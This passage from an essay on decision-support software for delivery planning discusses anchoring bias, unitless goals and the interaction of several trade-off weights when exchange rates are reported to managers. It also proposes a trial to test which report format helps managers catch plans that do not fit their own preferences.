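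Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) traces the idea to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 work and notes that the starting number can even be irrelevant to the question. A manager who would have said $150 unprompted might see $64 and raise it only to $80. The solver would still return B, and the record would now show that the manager had reviewed the price.

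This objection is serious, because the report exists to let the manager correct the exchange rate. The simplest defence is to ask for the manager's view before showing the rate, but the main attraction of a report is that managers don't have to answer questions. The report could also leave out the rate and show only the neighbouring plans. Managers might still favour whichever plan the software listed first, but they would at least be comparing real outcomes.

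Anchoring is stronger in some conditions than in others. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people estimated when a bus would arrive. Their bias varied with how heavily time and mistakes were penalized, and incentives reduced it. The theory behind the experiment predicts the most anchoring when taking time is heavily penalized and errors aren't penalized at all. A dispatcher with vans waiting, whose bonus doesn't depend on late deliveries, is close to that case. Having the dispatcher review the exchange rate once a month, away from the morning rush, would probably produce better corrections than asking for approval every day.

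### Goals without units

A manager can easily interpret an exchange rate in dollars per late delivery, but not one in dollars per unit of customer happiness. If a system scores happiness from −10 to 20, a manager can't judge whether the trade-off is reasonable from the exchange rate for one point, even if that rate is exact.

Sukkerd and colleagues faced this problem with the robot's intrusiveness, which has no standard measure. The software assigns penalties to different degrees of intrusion. Its explanation leaves out the total penalty and shows that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. A delivery report could likewise show that 15 parcels will be a few minutes late and 5 will be more than an hour late.

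The software needs penalties that set how many slightly late parcels are as bad as one very late parcel. The report could state this as a rate, such as "one parcel over an hour late counts as much as six that are a few minutes late". Managers can judge that rate without putting a price on happiness.

### Too many pairs of goals

With n goals, there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, or 10 for five goals and 45 for ten. Few managers would read 45 exchange rates, but for a weighted sum the program needs to report only n − 1 of them, because the rest follow by division. If a late delivery carries a penalty of $64 and an hour of overtime carries one of $32, one late delivery counts as much as two hours of overtime. The program can shorten the list further by showing only the rates that would change the plan if they doubled or halved.

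The range for each price holds only while the other prices stay the same. Suppose plan B needs 10 more hours of overtime than plan A. If overtime is free, B beats A at any price above $50 per late delivery. At $32 an hour, the extra overtime adds $320 to B's cost, so the breakpoint rises to $66 and a price of $64 now leads to plan A. A manager who checked each price separately against its own range could miss this. With many goals, comparing two or three nearby plans is probably more reliable than listing rates, since each comparison includes every goal.

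### A trial that would settle the question

No published trial appears to have tested whether reporting the exchange rate helps the people responsible for a plan notice a trade-off they would reject. A good trial would recruit delivery managers and, some weeks before the test, have each choose between pairs of plans until the choices narrow down the exchange rate that manager would accept. The delay matters because a manager who has just worked out a rate will find it easier to spot a wrong one.

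Each manager would then receive a recommended plan with one of four reports:

- the plan alone
- the plan and the weights
- the plan, the price of a late delivery and the range in which the plan stays best
- the plan and its neighbours, with the differences in cost and lateness

Half the managers in each group would get a plan that fits their own exchange rate, and the rest would get a wrong plan, meaning one that doesn't fit. The main result would be how often managers change a wrong plan compared with how often they change a right one, because a report that led them to change every plan would be no better than one that led them to change none. If 40% of managers who saw only the plan corrected a wrong one, detecting a rise to 60% would take about 97 managers with a wrong plan in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

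The researchers should test understanding separately. They could tell managers that a new plan costs $900 more than B and has ten fewer late deliveries, then ask whether the software would switch to it. The correct answer is no, because the new plan costs an extra $90 for each late delivery avoided and the software accepts at most $64. Managers who misread "$50 to $133" as the range the software accepts would say yes.

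Researchers could test for anchoring separately. Plan B is best at both $55 and $125, so they could set the weights to produce either price and show managers the same plan with a different price beside it. If managers who saw $125 later named higher prices than those who saw $55, the number must have influenced them, because everything else was identical. Researchers could also ask some managers for their price before showing them the report, to test whether naming a price first protects them from anchoring.

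If managers caught as many wrong plans by comparing each plan with its neighbours as by looking at the price, and anchored less, firms should show them the neighbouring plans and log the price for whoever maintains the software. The maintainer would still need the price to notice that the taxi plan had raised it from $64 to $161. The trial should also run for several weeks, because a manager who reads the report carefully on the first morning may be skipping it by the tenth.
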